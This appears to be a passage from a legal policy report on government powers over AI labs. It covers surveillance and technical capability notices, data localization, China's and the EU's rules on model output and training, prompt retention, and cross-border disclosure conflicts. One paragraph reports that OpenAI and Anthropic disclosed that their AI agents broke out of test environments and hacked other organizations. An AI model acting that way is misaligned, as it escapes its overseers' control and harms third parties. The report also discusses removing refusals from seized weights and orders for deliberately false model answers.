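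The government can't veto a change it is notified of, but it can respond by issuing a technical capability notice. The company can then ask for a review, during which it doesn't have to obey the part of the notice it disputes. But until the review ends, it may not change the affected service in a way that would make it less able to help the government. The Home Secretary could therefore delay a new privacy feature for as long as the review lasts, without having shown that the notice is lawful.

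### Apple's encrypted backups

Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data, including backups and photos, on the user's devices. Apple can't read this data and so can't provide it in response to a warrant.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had ordered Apple to be able to provide access to this data worldwide. Apple withdrew the setting from Britain that month and brought a claim before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. As of November 21, 2026, new British users still could not turn the setting on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Existing users will have to turn it off to keep using their iCloud accounts, but Apple had announced no deadline. The setting remains available elsewhere, so Apple has forked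 its product for one country.

*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) suggests that Apple complied by withdrawing the setting. That would make sense if the order covered only British users. It fits poorly with the order reported in February 2025, because Apple still couldn't read the protected backups of French or American users.

The Trump administration objected to the first order. On August 19, 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door to Americans' encrypted data. On October 1, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. The new order applies only to users in Britain, according to later Financial Times reporting summarized in Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*.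 British officials told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw it. Limiting the order to British users seems to have removed most of the American objection, though Apple still opposed it.

The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple filed a second in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have brought their own challenge.

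Much of the litigation so far has been about secrecy. The government wanted to hide even the existence of Apple's claim, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused to allow this in April 2025. The government still refused to confirm or deny that it had given Apple a notice. In February 2026 the Information Commissioner, who hears appeals over freedom of information requests, accepted that refusal in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*.

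On November 19, 2026, the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice. Crane (2026), in a summary from the chambers of lawyers on both sides, reports that the judges inferred that the government had authorized officials to brief the press about it. They concluded that confirming the notice would not damage national security, because anyone with a passing interest already knew. Keenan and Basri write that no court had before confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes. The notice's contents remain secret.

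The secrecy also limited what Apple could tell American politicians. According to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), two members of Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General and Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. An American lab under a British notice could have the same trouble asking its own legislators for help.

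The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues that the Act may not allow the government to regulate the security and privacy services a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. The government replies that the notice only makes Apple "maintain the ability" to help the police and intelligence agencies, as it has done for years. The government's argument is strongest for the ordinary iCloud settings, under which Apple holds the keys, and weaker for Advanced Data Protection, because Apple would have to regain an ability it deliberately gave up.

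The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. In 2025 the tribunal had planned to hear the case early in 2026, according to Privacy International's *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders to be heard*. British users will have gone about two years without the setting before a court considers whether the government could lawfully demand access.

A lab's servers usually have to read a prompt to answer it. An order to remove encryption would matter little to a lab that already handles chats in readable form, but more to one that designed its service so that its own staff couldn't see them.

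### Australia's three kinds of notice

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of December 2018 covers anyone who provides an electronic service with at least one user in the country, so it almost certainly covers a chatbot. It created three kinds of demand.

| Demand | Who makes it | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of a police or intelligence agency | Nothing, because the request is voluntary |
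| Technical assistance notice | The head of a police agency or of the domestic intelligence agency | Give help it is already able to give |
| Technical capability notice | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Build a new ability to help |

A judge doesn't have to approve either of the two compulsory notices, but a company that receives a proposed capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a former judge. The notices can't replace a warrant where the law would otherwise require one. When the Act passed, a company that disobeyed a notice risked a penalty of about A$10 million.

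None of the three can require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into encryption, authentication or another form of electronic protection. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology". The definition excludes a weakness introduced only into technology connected with a particular person, unless that weakness is likely to endanger the security of other people's information.

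Parliament didn't define "class of technology". The class could be all iPhones or only one model sold in one country. A company would prefer the smaller class because more weaknesses would then count as systemic. No Australian court is publicly known to have settled the point.

The ban on systemic weaknesses protects less of an AI product than its name suggests. A change that leaves encryption and passwords alone probably isn't a systemic weakness, no matter how many users it affects. A model's trained refusals don't seem to count as "electronic protection" either, so a lab couldn't easily use the ban to defend them.

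### India's decryption power

Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act lets the central government or a state government order the interception, monitoring or decryption of information in any computer. The grounds include national security, public order and the investigation of any offense. A company must provide "all facilities and technical assistance", and anyone who fails to help can go to prison for up to seven years.

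A senior official in a home affairs ministry normally approves each order, and a committee of officials reviews it afterwards. No judge takes part. Rules issued in 2009 limit decryption to information that the company itself encrypted or for which it controls the key. An order under section 69 therefore probably couldn't make Apple decrypt backups when only the user has the key.

It is less clear whether "technical assistance" includes building something new. The words are broad, but the section mainly covers access to information that a computer creates, sends, receives or stores, and it doesn't mention redesigning a service. In December 2018, the government authorized ten agencies to use the power. Petitioners then challenged the power in India's Supreme Court, but no ruling is publicly known.

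### The FBI and the locked iPhone

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used but didn't have the passcode. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI keep guessing passcodes. The software would disable a function that could erase the phone's data after ten wrong guesses, remove the delays between guesses and let a computer enter the guesses. It was supposed to work only on that phone.

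The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the Act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order burdened it and whether the FBI needed its help.

Apple argued that writing new software was a much heavier burden, estimating that it would take six to ten staff two to four weeks. It also argued that the First Amendment protected it from having to write code it objected to. The government replied that Apple was closely connected to the case because it had designed the phone and controlled which software could run on it. The government also argued that the work was modest for so large a company.

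Later that month James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused to order Apple to unlock a phone in a drug case. He concluded that the Act did not give courts a power that Congress had considered but not granted. Apple already had the technical means to open that older phone, so his reasoning would apply even more strongly to an order to create something new.

In March the FBI got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and dropped its case. It abandoned the Brooklyn case in April after someone supplied the passcode. The two magistrates had reached opposite conclusions, and neither decision binds another court.

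### Three orders to a lab

Suppose a lab deletes chats as soon as users close them. A government could order it to keep them, to report certain users in real time, or to quietly change how the model answers one group. No such surveillance order to an AI lab is publicly known, but a lab that received one in Britain would have to keep it secret.

| Order | Britain | Australia | India | United States |
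|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep deleted chats | One suspect's, with a warrant | Probably one suspect's, with a warrant | One suspect's | Usually only chats that still exist |
| Report certain users in real time | Yes, with a warrant | Probably, with a warrant | Yes | Probably, with a wiretap order |
| Quietly change answers | Not clearly | Possibly | Not clearly | Not clearly |

**Keeping chats.** With a British warrant, officials could make the lab copy a suspect's chats before deleting them. They would have much more trouble making it keep everyone's. Britain's separate data retention notices cover only specified communications data, which excludes most of what people write. The government might argue that a lab that starts deleting chats can no longer help with later warrants. Apple's case could show how far a notice can stop a company from making its design more private.

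An Australian agency could probably have the lab suspend deletion of a suspect's chats, because the Act allows notices about changes to a service. An order covering every user would be harder to defend as reasonable and proportionate, which the Act also requires. In India, section 69 allows officials to collect a suspect's new chats, and section 67C lets the central government prescribe what online services must retain.

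US investigators can tell a provider to preserve a user's existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request once, but this doesn't oblige the provider to keep future chats. A court can impose that duty in a lawsuit. In May 2025, a magistrate judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, a duty that lasted until September. The order was meant to preserve evidence rather than monitor users, but it shows that a US court can suspend a lab's deletion policy.

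**Reporting users.** If a warrant names the users, British law fits this order best, because the 2018 regulations expressly cover near-real-time delivery. India's power to intercept and monitor also covers it. In Australia, an agency with a warrant could use a technical assistance notice if the lab could already forward chats. A capability notice can't make a telecommunications service build an interception capability, and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as such a service.

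In the United States, a judge who issues a wiretap order can also require the provider to give technical assistance with minimal interference to its service. In 2003 a federal appeals court rejected an order requiring a company to let the FBI listen through a car's emergency system, because the surveillance disabled the service. A lab could probably forward copies of chats without disrupting anything, so that ruling would give it little protection.

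The order would be more doubtful if it covered everyone who asked how to make explosives. The lab would have to search all its users' chats and decide which ones matched. A British interception warrant can cover people who carry on a particular activity, and the government could argue that asking how to make explosives counts as one. India's rules go further and allow an order about a particular subject. No court is publicly known to have applied either country's law on this to a chatbot.

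**Changing answers.** An agency might want the model to give suspected bomb-makers instructions that don't work. Australia's Act comes closest to covering this, because its list of possible assistance includes modifying a service, substituting one service for another and concealing covert action. The agency would still have to show that the change served a permitted purpose, such as preventing a serious crime, and was reasonable and proportionate.

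Britain's regulations cover obtaining information, so they don't seem to allow a change meant only to mislead. If the model asked suspects where they kept their chemicals, the government could argue that the change was equipment interference, but it couldn't ask a British court to enforce that notice against a lab abroad. A British national security notice is broader. It can require any steps the Home Secretary considers necessary, but it applies only to operators in Britain and needs a Judicial Commissioner's approval. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* warns that the government could use notices to make companies send false security updates. A false answer from a model would raise much the same objection, though no court is publicly known to have decided whether the power goes that far.

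Section 69 allows Indian officials to obtain information but doesn't mention altering what a service tells its users. The All Writs Act would be an even weaker basis for ordering false answers than it was for ordering Apple to help unlock an iPhone. The FBI wanted Apple's software to carry out a search that a judge had already approved, whereas false answers wouldn't execute a warrant. The lab would also have a stronger First Amendment argument than Apple had, because the government would be dictating the words the lab's product tells the public.

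## Can one service meet every country's rules on data storage and model output?

Surveillance orders usually concern a few suspects, but rules on data storage and model output cover every user in a country from the day a lab starts serving it. A lab can meet many of the storage rules without changing its model by choosing where to store records and run servers. China's output rules are harder to confine to one country because they also cover training data.

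### Three duties that look alike

"Data localization" can mean a duty to keep a copy of data in a country, a duty to store or process data only there, or sometimes a ban on sending data to particular places. The difference matters because labs use the same servers for several countries. When a user in Hanoi asks a chatbot a question, the prompt may travel to Singapore, where servers that hold the model's weights process it alongside prompts from a dozen other countries. The answer goes back to Hanoi, and the lab may keep a record of the prompt and the answer.

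Vietnam's Decree 53 of 2022 requires only a local copy. Vietnamese companies must store certain user data in the country, such as account details. A foreign company in one of ten listed lines of business, which include online chat, has to do so only if the Minister of Public Security orders it, after someone has used its service to break the cybersecurity law and the company has failed to cooperate. It must then keep the data in Vietnam for at least 24 months, but it may keep another copy elsewhere. A lab under such an order could leave its model in Singapore and send the records back to a rented server in Hanoi. (A new cybersecurity law replaced the one behind the decree on July 1, 2026, so the details may change.)

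Russia tightened its data storage rule on July 1, 2025. Article 18(5) of its personal data law used to require companies to use databases in Russia when they collected citizens' personal data, but it let them run parallel databases abroad. It now forbids them to record, store or retrieve the data in foreign databases at the collection stage. Other provisions still govern later transfers, so a company can probably send a copy abroad once the original is in Russia and it has notified the regulator. It is less clear whether a prompt held in a foreign server's memory for two seconds counts as recorded in a database.

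A law can also require local storage while allowing foreign processing. Since 2018, the Reserve Bank of India has required payment companies to store payment data only in India, but they may process a payment abroad if they delete the foreign copy within about a day.

China's rules make foreign processing difficult for any popular service. Article 40 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle a lot of personal information to store in China the personal information they collect there, and to pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Rules from March 2024 require the assessment once a company has sent out personal information on more than a million people since the start of the year, or sensitive information on 10,000. A successful chatbot would soon pass either threshold. Since a model has to process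 a prompt to answer it, the lab would in practice have to run the model in China.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies store personal data outside Europe but restricts where they may send it. It allows transfers to countries with adequate protection or under approved contract terms. In 2023, the European Commission found US protection adequate for data sent to companies that join a certification scheme. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, though an appeal followed. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, so a careful lab would plan for losing this one too. Storing the data on European servers would help only if staff in the United States could not see it. If an engineer at a lab's American parent company opens a flagged chat that its Irish subsidiary stores in Frankfurt, European data protection authorities count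 that as a transfer.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has the opposite default. Section 16 allows transfers to any country except those the government names. Under the timetable published in November 2025, the section takes effect in May 2027. The government will also be able to require large companies to keep specified kinds of personal data in India.

### Weights on local servers

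Of the rules on data storage and model output, a requirement to process data only inside a country poses the greatest security risk, because the lab has to keep a copy of the model's weights there. Police can seize the server, and intelligence officers can order local staff to give them access. Whoever takes the weights can remove the model's trained refusals, and the lab can't get the copy back.

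Encryption only partly protects a model's weights. A lab can encrypt them on disk, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Some newer chips also keep data encrypted in memory, and the lab can hold the keys abroad and release them only to machines verified to be running approved software. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue broke protections of this kind with an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a cheap device attached to a server's memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a state can easily get within its own territory.

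Labs already accept some of this risk. Anthropic's regional options in Europe presumably put copies of its weights in several countries. The risk would be much larger in a country whose agencies can enter the data center without a court order. If a government mainly wants police to have access to records, a lab does better to offer it local copies of the logs and keep the weights elsewhere.

### What China requires of a model's answers

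China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an interface for other developers. The measures exempt research and a company's internal use. They took effect on August 15, 2023, and regulators have since added standards and narrower rules. According to Latham & Watkins, one of these covers human-like AI services from July 15, 2026.

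China's measures require providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and prevent content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. They hold a provider responsible as the producer of whatever its model generates. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. It must also keep records of users who use its service to break the law, and report them.

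In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Apps that call a model somebody else has already filed go through a separate procedure, registration with a local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of newly filed services, gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by October 31, 2026. A Chinese developer could not register an app built on Claude, because nobody has filed Claude.

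*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the tests and has been in force since November 1, 2025. It keeps the 31 risks from the February 2024 guidance. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, beliefs and heroic martyrs, so a model that refuses everything about Chinese politics would fail.

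A lab that relied only on a filter to catch forbidden answers before they reached users would seem to fail the standard's 90% requirement. That requirement applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any further processing. The lab might still pass with the same weights it uses elsewhere if it gave the model special instructions in China, since these change what the model itself produces.

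The standard also covers training data. If more than 5% of a source's content is illegal or "unhealthy", the provider may not use that source, and it must filter the data from all other sources before training. American labs have already trained most of their models on a lot of text that Chinese law forbids, and instructions given to a model afterwards can't change that. To comply fully with this part of the standard, a lab would have to train a second model, or train its only model on data that meets China's rules.

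It is unclear how strictly officials apply these rules. The standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that its stricter parts are enforceable in such a competitive industry. But regulators do act against services already on the market. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly digest, reports that the first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules.

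A foreign lab that serves users in China from abroad without complying with China's generative AI rules is likely to be blocked, because Article 20 of those rules requires the regulator to have other agencies take "technical measures" against such services. The rules don't cover what the lab does for users in other countries.

### What the EU requires, and how it can enforce it

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models concern documentation and risk, and they don't list opinions that a model may not express. According to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), every provider of a closed model must prepare technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a policy for complying with EU copyright law and a summary of the training content. A lab outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

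The law places heavier duties on providers of models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk, a threshold the European Commission was reviewing. According to RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, these providers must test their models adversarially, reduce the risks the models could cause across the EU, and report serious incidents.

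These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents and access to a model for testing (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may then "request" that a lab comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A lab that ignores such a request can be fined for that alone. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A lab with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, even if little of that turnover came from Europe.

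The European procedure gives a lab much more protection than the letter that took Fable 5 offline in June. Before fining a lab, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine or change its amount. The Commission calls technical talks with labs its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If a lab offers during these talks to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June served a similar purpose.

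The first test of these powers may come soon. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December 2026 the Commission was assessing the two labs' replies to its questions and could open formal investigations that month. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such incidents, and some cite its research exemption, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. If the Commission wins that argument, EU law will govern how a lab in San Francisco tests its models as well as what it sells in Europe. The lab could hardly apply the rules only to its European version, because it tests a model before making regional versions.

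### Can one model satisfy both?

In many areas one service can meet both Chinese and EU rules, because they don't contradict each other. The Chinese standard forbids training on web pages whose owners have opted out of crawling, and EU copyright law lets owners opt their works out in much the same way. A lab that respects these notices everywhere satisfies both on this point. It can also run Chinese and European safety tests on the same model. If China is stricter about protecting minors, the lab can apply the stricter rule to minors everywhere. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes one such rule, which bars services from offering minors a virtual partner or relative.

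Political content is different, even though the laws don't conflict. Suppose a user in Lyon asks what happened around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to answer, and nothing in the AI Act clearly requires a lab to do better. A lab could therefore ship one censored model in both China and the EU without breaking the law in either. The strongest European objection would be that a model that systematically slants political answers is a systemic risk, because the EU's code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation among the risks labs must assess. That argument might work against a model built to persuade people, but not against one that only refuses to answer, because refusing doesn't manipulate the user.

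The obstacles to a single service are the lab's own policy, such as Anthropic's ban on censorship, and its customers. Few people in France would pay for a chatbot that follows China's rules. A lab that wants to serve users in both countries would need a separate version for China. Because China's measures cover only services offered to the mainland public, the lab could limit that version to the mainland.

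A separate version would also be easier to maintain. The standard calls for a list of at least 10,000 banned or sensitive keywords, updated at least weekly, and test questions updated monthly. A lab can change a filter that often, but it can't retrain a global model every time the list of sensitive topics grows.

### Thirty days of customers' prompts

A safeguard can conflict with data law. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has by default kept every customer's prompts and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors for at least 30 days. Many businesses had bought "zero data retention", under which the lab analyzes a prompt and then discards it.

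Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores the data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden question, hoping one will get through, or spread a hacking campaign over several innocent-looking conversations. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored data. A small group of reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

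For the new models, the rule overrode companies' zero-retention agreements and had no opt-out, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* said, but older models stayed under the old terms. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* says an administrator has to turn on retention and accept extra contract terms before a workspace can use a covered model. A hospital could therefore use Fable 5 for software in one workspace and an older model for patients' records in another.

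The administrator's click settles the contract between the two companies. It doesn't settle anything for the patients, whose rights come from the GDPR.

The GDPR requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires, but it sets no maximum number of days. Anthropic can reasonably argue that finding attacks is a legitimate purpose and that 30 days is a moderate period for it. Its position is weaker when a business sends it personal data. Anthropic normally handles that data on the business's instructions, but by keeping it for a purpose of its own, it probably takes on full legal responsibility for that use. Its position is also weaker if the prompts contain health data, because the GDPR then requires a further specific ground in addition to a legitimate purpose.

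Anthropic could use the AI Act, at most, to support the claim that it stores prompts for a legitimate purpose. The Act requires labs to reduce systemic risks, but it leaves the GDPR in force and has no provision on keeping prompts for 30 days.

The necessity argument became harder to make in August, when OpenAI announced a system that looks for misuse across related conversations and sends the company only a narrow warning signal. The data stays on the customer's servers or under customer-controlled encryption keys (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)). The week before, Anthropic had written in a risk report that its own data retention rule was essential, though it would be unpopular and could hurt its business. A European regulator would want to know why Anthropic had to hold the data if a competitor could do similar work without holding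 it. The answer depends on whether OpenAI's system catches as much misuse, which was hard to judge while OpenAI was still testing it with its first customers.

Anthropic changed course in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Anthropic's software still scans the records, but its warnings go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to provide staff to handle the warnings.

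The CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. As of late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default. Eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention until a new system was ready, but Anthropic could withdraw that arrangement. Its usage policy and real-time filters still applied to these customers.

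This compromise also helps with data localization. If a bank in Mumbai pasted payment records into Claude and the lab kept them in Oregon for 30 days, the bank would have trouble with India's central bank. It would have much less trouble if the log stayed in its own account in India. The lab also has fewer records to produce under a warrant, although investigators can go to the bank instead.

This arrangement protects less well when the customer is the attacker. A bank whose login details have been stolen will act on a warning, but a company planning a cyberattack would be warned about its own conduct. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which customers are eligible, and a large regulated bank is unlikely to launch a cyberattack. The safeguard now varies with how much Anthropic trusts the customer, whatever country the customer is in.

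A lab's service will probably have to vary somewhat by country anyway. From May 2027, rules that India published in November 2025 will require companies to keep personal data and the logs of its processing for at least a year. A lab would struggle to justify keeping everything that long in Europe, so it would probably need separate retention periods, as in the invented example of countries A and B.

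## When two countries' laws conflict, which does a company obey?

When one country orders a company to disclose records that another country forbids it to hand over, separate retention periods don't help. The company usually obeys whichever country has more power over its staff and money. For American labs, that is nearly always the United States, where judges consider a foreign prohibition but don't accept it as an excuse by itself.

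### How American courts weigh foreign law

During the Second World War, the US government seized property that it believed belonged to the enemy. A Swiss holding company, Société Internationale, sued to get some of it back, and a US court ordered the company to produce the records of a Swiss bank, Sturzenegger. The Swiss Federal Attorney concluded that producing them would violate Swiss laws on bank secrecy and economic espionage. He "confiscated" the records, which meant the bank kept them but could not pass them on. The US court then dismissed the company's suit.

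In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the lower court could order the company to produce its records regardless of Swiss law. But it reversed the dismissal of the company's lawsuit because the company had tried in good faith to get the records released. The lower court could still draw inferences against the company about facts that the missing records might have proved. Since then, foreign law has had less effect on whether an American judge may issue an order than on how severely the judge punishes a company that can't obey.

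The Court returned to the problem in *Aérospatiale* (1987), after a French-made plane crashed in Iowa and the injured asked its makers for documents held in France. France had a blocking statute, a law that forbids a company to comply with another state's orders. The manufacturers wanted American courts to try the slower channels of an international evidence treaty first. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to make this a general rule and told judges to consider comity, the practice of weighing another state's interests before ordering conduct that the state forbids. It listed five factors:

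- how important the information is to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- whether refusal would harm American interests more than compliance would harm the other state's

Many lower courts also consider how much hardship the company faces and whether it has acted in good faith.

These factors leave judges a lot of freedom, and judges often order companies to hand over documents. According to Gibbons Law Alert's *Judge Scheindlin Weighs Comity Concerns and Orders Production of Documents*, a New York judge made the Bank of China produce documents even though this violated Chinese law. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against each of three Chinese banks that had withheld records from an investigation into North Korean finance.

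Judges also ask whether the other state enforces its prohibition. France passed its blocking statute in its present form in 1980, but the first known conviction came in 2007, with a fine of €10,000. A company has a stronger argument if it can cite a prosecution as well as the statute. A state that wants American judges to respect its blocking statute therefore has a reason to punish companies that break it to comply with American law.

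### What the CLOUD Act changed

In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, arguing that an American warrant did not cover them. Congress settled the question with the CLOUD Act of 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2713* now requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is located.

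Congress did not define "control", as *Defining the Scope of Possession, Custody, or Control* (2020) points out. If engineers in San Francisco can retrieve a chat from a server in Frankfurt, the lab almost certainly controls it. Control is less clear if only a European subsidiary can open the records and its American parent would have to order it to. If only the customer has the encryption key, the lab can at most hand over encrypted data.

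The Act also created a narrow right to object on grounds of foreign law. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets a provider challenge an order for content if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a US person (which includes citizens and permanent residents) nor a US resident, and that disclosure would create a material risk of violating the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The provider normally has 14 days to file. While the challenge is pending, it has to preserve the data but generally doesn't have to produce it.

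The judge may cancel or narrow the order only if disclosure would violate the foreign law and "the interests of justice" favor the provider. The statute lists its own comity factors, including the penalties the provider faces, the customer's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the information in time by less harmful means.

A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act and its own law gives providers a similar chance to object. Only two agreements are publicly known to be in force, with Britain since October 2022 and with Australia since January 2024. For any other country, a provider must rely on the older case law, which Inside Privacy's *CLOUD Act Creates New Framework for Cross-Border Data Access* notes the Act preserved. An American lab that fears a fine in the EU therefore can't use the new procedure. The EU and the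 United States began negotiating an agreement in 2019, but no resulting agreement is publicly known. The Cross-Border Data Forum thinks a single member state could qualify but doubts the EU as a whole could.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* explains that CLOUD Act agreements remove conflicts by having both countries lift legal barriers that would stop a company from answering the other's qualifying orders. The orders must concern serious crime, which the British agreement defines as an offense with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

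Britain uses its agreement more than the United States does, because so many Britons use American services. The agreement lifts the US ban on disclosing message contents when an order qualifies, so British police investigating a man in Leeds can send the order directly to an American provider. The Justice Department told Congress that by October 2024 British authorities had made more than 20,000 requests this way, while American authorities had sent 63 to British providers.

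### European laws against disclosure

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. But the article leaves intact the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, so a company may sometimes comply voluntarily with an order that no European court would enforce.

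The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, explained in June 2025 when a company may give personal data to a foreign authority. Its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) requires first a legal basis for disclosing the data, then a separate ground for sending it outside the EU. A foreign order provides neither. If a treaty offers a channel between governments, the company should generally refer the foreign authority there.

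The EDPB's guidelines cover requests sent to a company in the EU. An American lab is more likely to face a different situation, in which an American agency serves the parent company in California and the parent asks its Irish subsidiary for the data. Article 48 doesn't apply then, and the subsidiary can comply if it passes the two-step test. The first step is harder because a duty under American law isn't a "legal obligation" for this purpose, and the EDPB accepts a company's legitimate interest in answering a foreign authority only in exceptional circumstances. The EU's 2023 decision that US data protection is adequate may satisfy the second step.

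Article 32 of the EU's Data Act, in force since September 12, 2025, sets a similar rule for non-personal data, such as the machine settings a factory engineer pastes into a chatbot. It applies to cloud services and probably to some of the services that labs sell to businesses. A provider must take adequate measures to prevent foreign government access that would violate European law. Without a treaty, it may obey a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be specific and proportionate, and lets a court review objections and consider the interests that European law protects. An American warrant might meet these conditions, but an order from a Chinese intelligence agency almost certainly wouldn't, since no court reviews it beforehand.

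The EU also makes the kind of demands it resists. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) explains that since August 18, 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to serve binding orders directly on a provider in another. The rules apply to any provider that offers services in the EU, wherever it stores the data, and those that disobey risk a fine of up to 2% of their worldwide turnover. A French order for chats held by an American lab could therefore conflict with the US ban on giving content to foreign governments. The lab would have ten days to object, and a French court would then weigh the two countries' interests, much as an American judge would.

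On November 23, 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments by December 19, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026). He argued that the Act includes judicial review, that many countries have similar laws, and that nobody should equate it with China's laws. The new European rules support his second argument, and the lack of prior court review in China supports the third. The first is less reassuring for Europeans, because the Act's right to object does not help them. Rubio also worried about French certification rules and a proposed EU law that would keep American providers out of sensitive contracts. Those measures follow from how the Act works, because a government that wants to keep its data out of American reach has to consider who owns the provider, not where the servers are.

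### China's approval rule and its new countermeasures

China's Data Security Law is stricter than the GDPR. Article 36 forbids any organization or person in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the government's approval. The fine is normally between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. In serious cases it can reach 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and the company can lose its license. If an American judge ordered Moonshot to produce chats from its servers in Beijing, the company would first need the Chinese government's approval, even if the disclosure were harmless.

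On April 13, 2026, China added broader regulations against foreign laws whose reach it considers improper. The Ministry of Justice can identify a foreign measure as improper, and nobody may then carry it out or help to do so. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) notes that only Chinese citizens and organizations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, can apply for an exemption. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue whoever complied with the foreign measure. The government can also put foreign companies on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their assets in China and bar Chinese firms from dealing with them.

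The regulations can apply to data protection measures as well as sanctions. Zheng, Ying and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, think they are also relevant to foreign court orders. China has not publicly used them against the CLOUD Act or an order to an AI lab. But on May 2 the commerce ministry used older powers to forbid compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese oil companies, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*.

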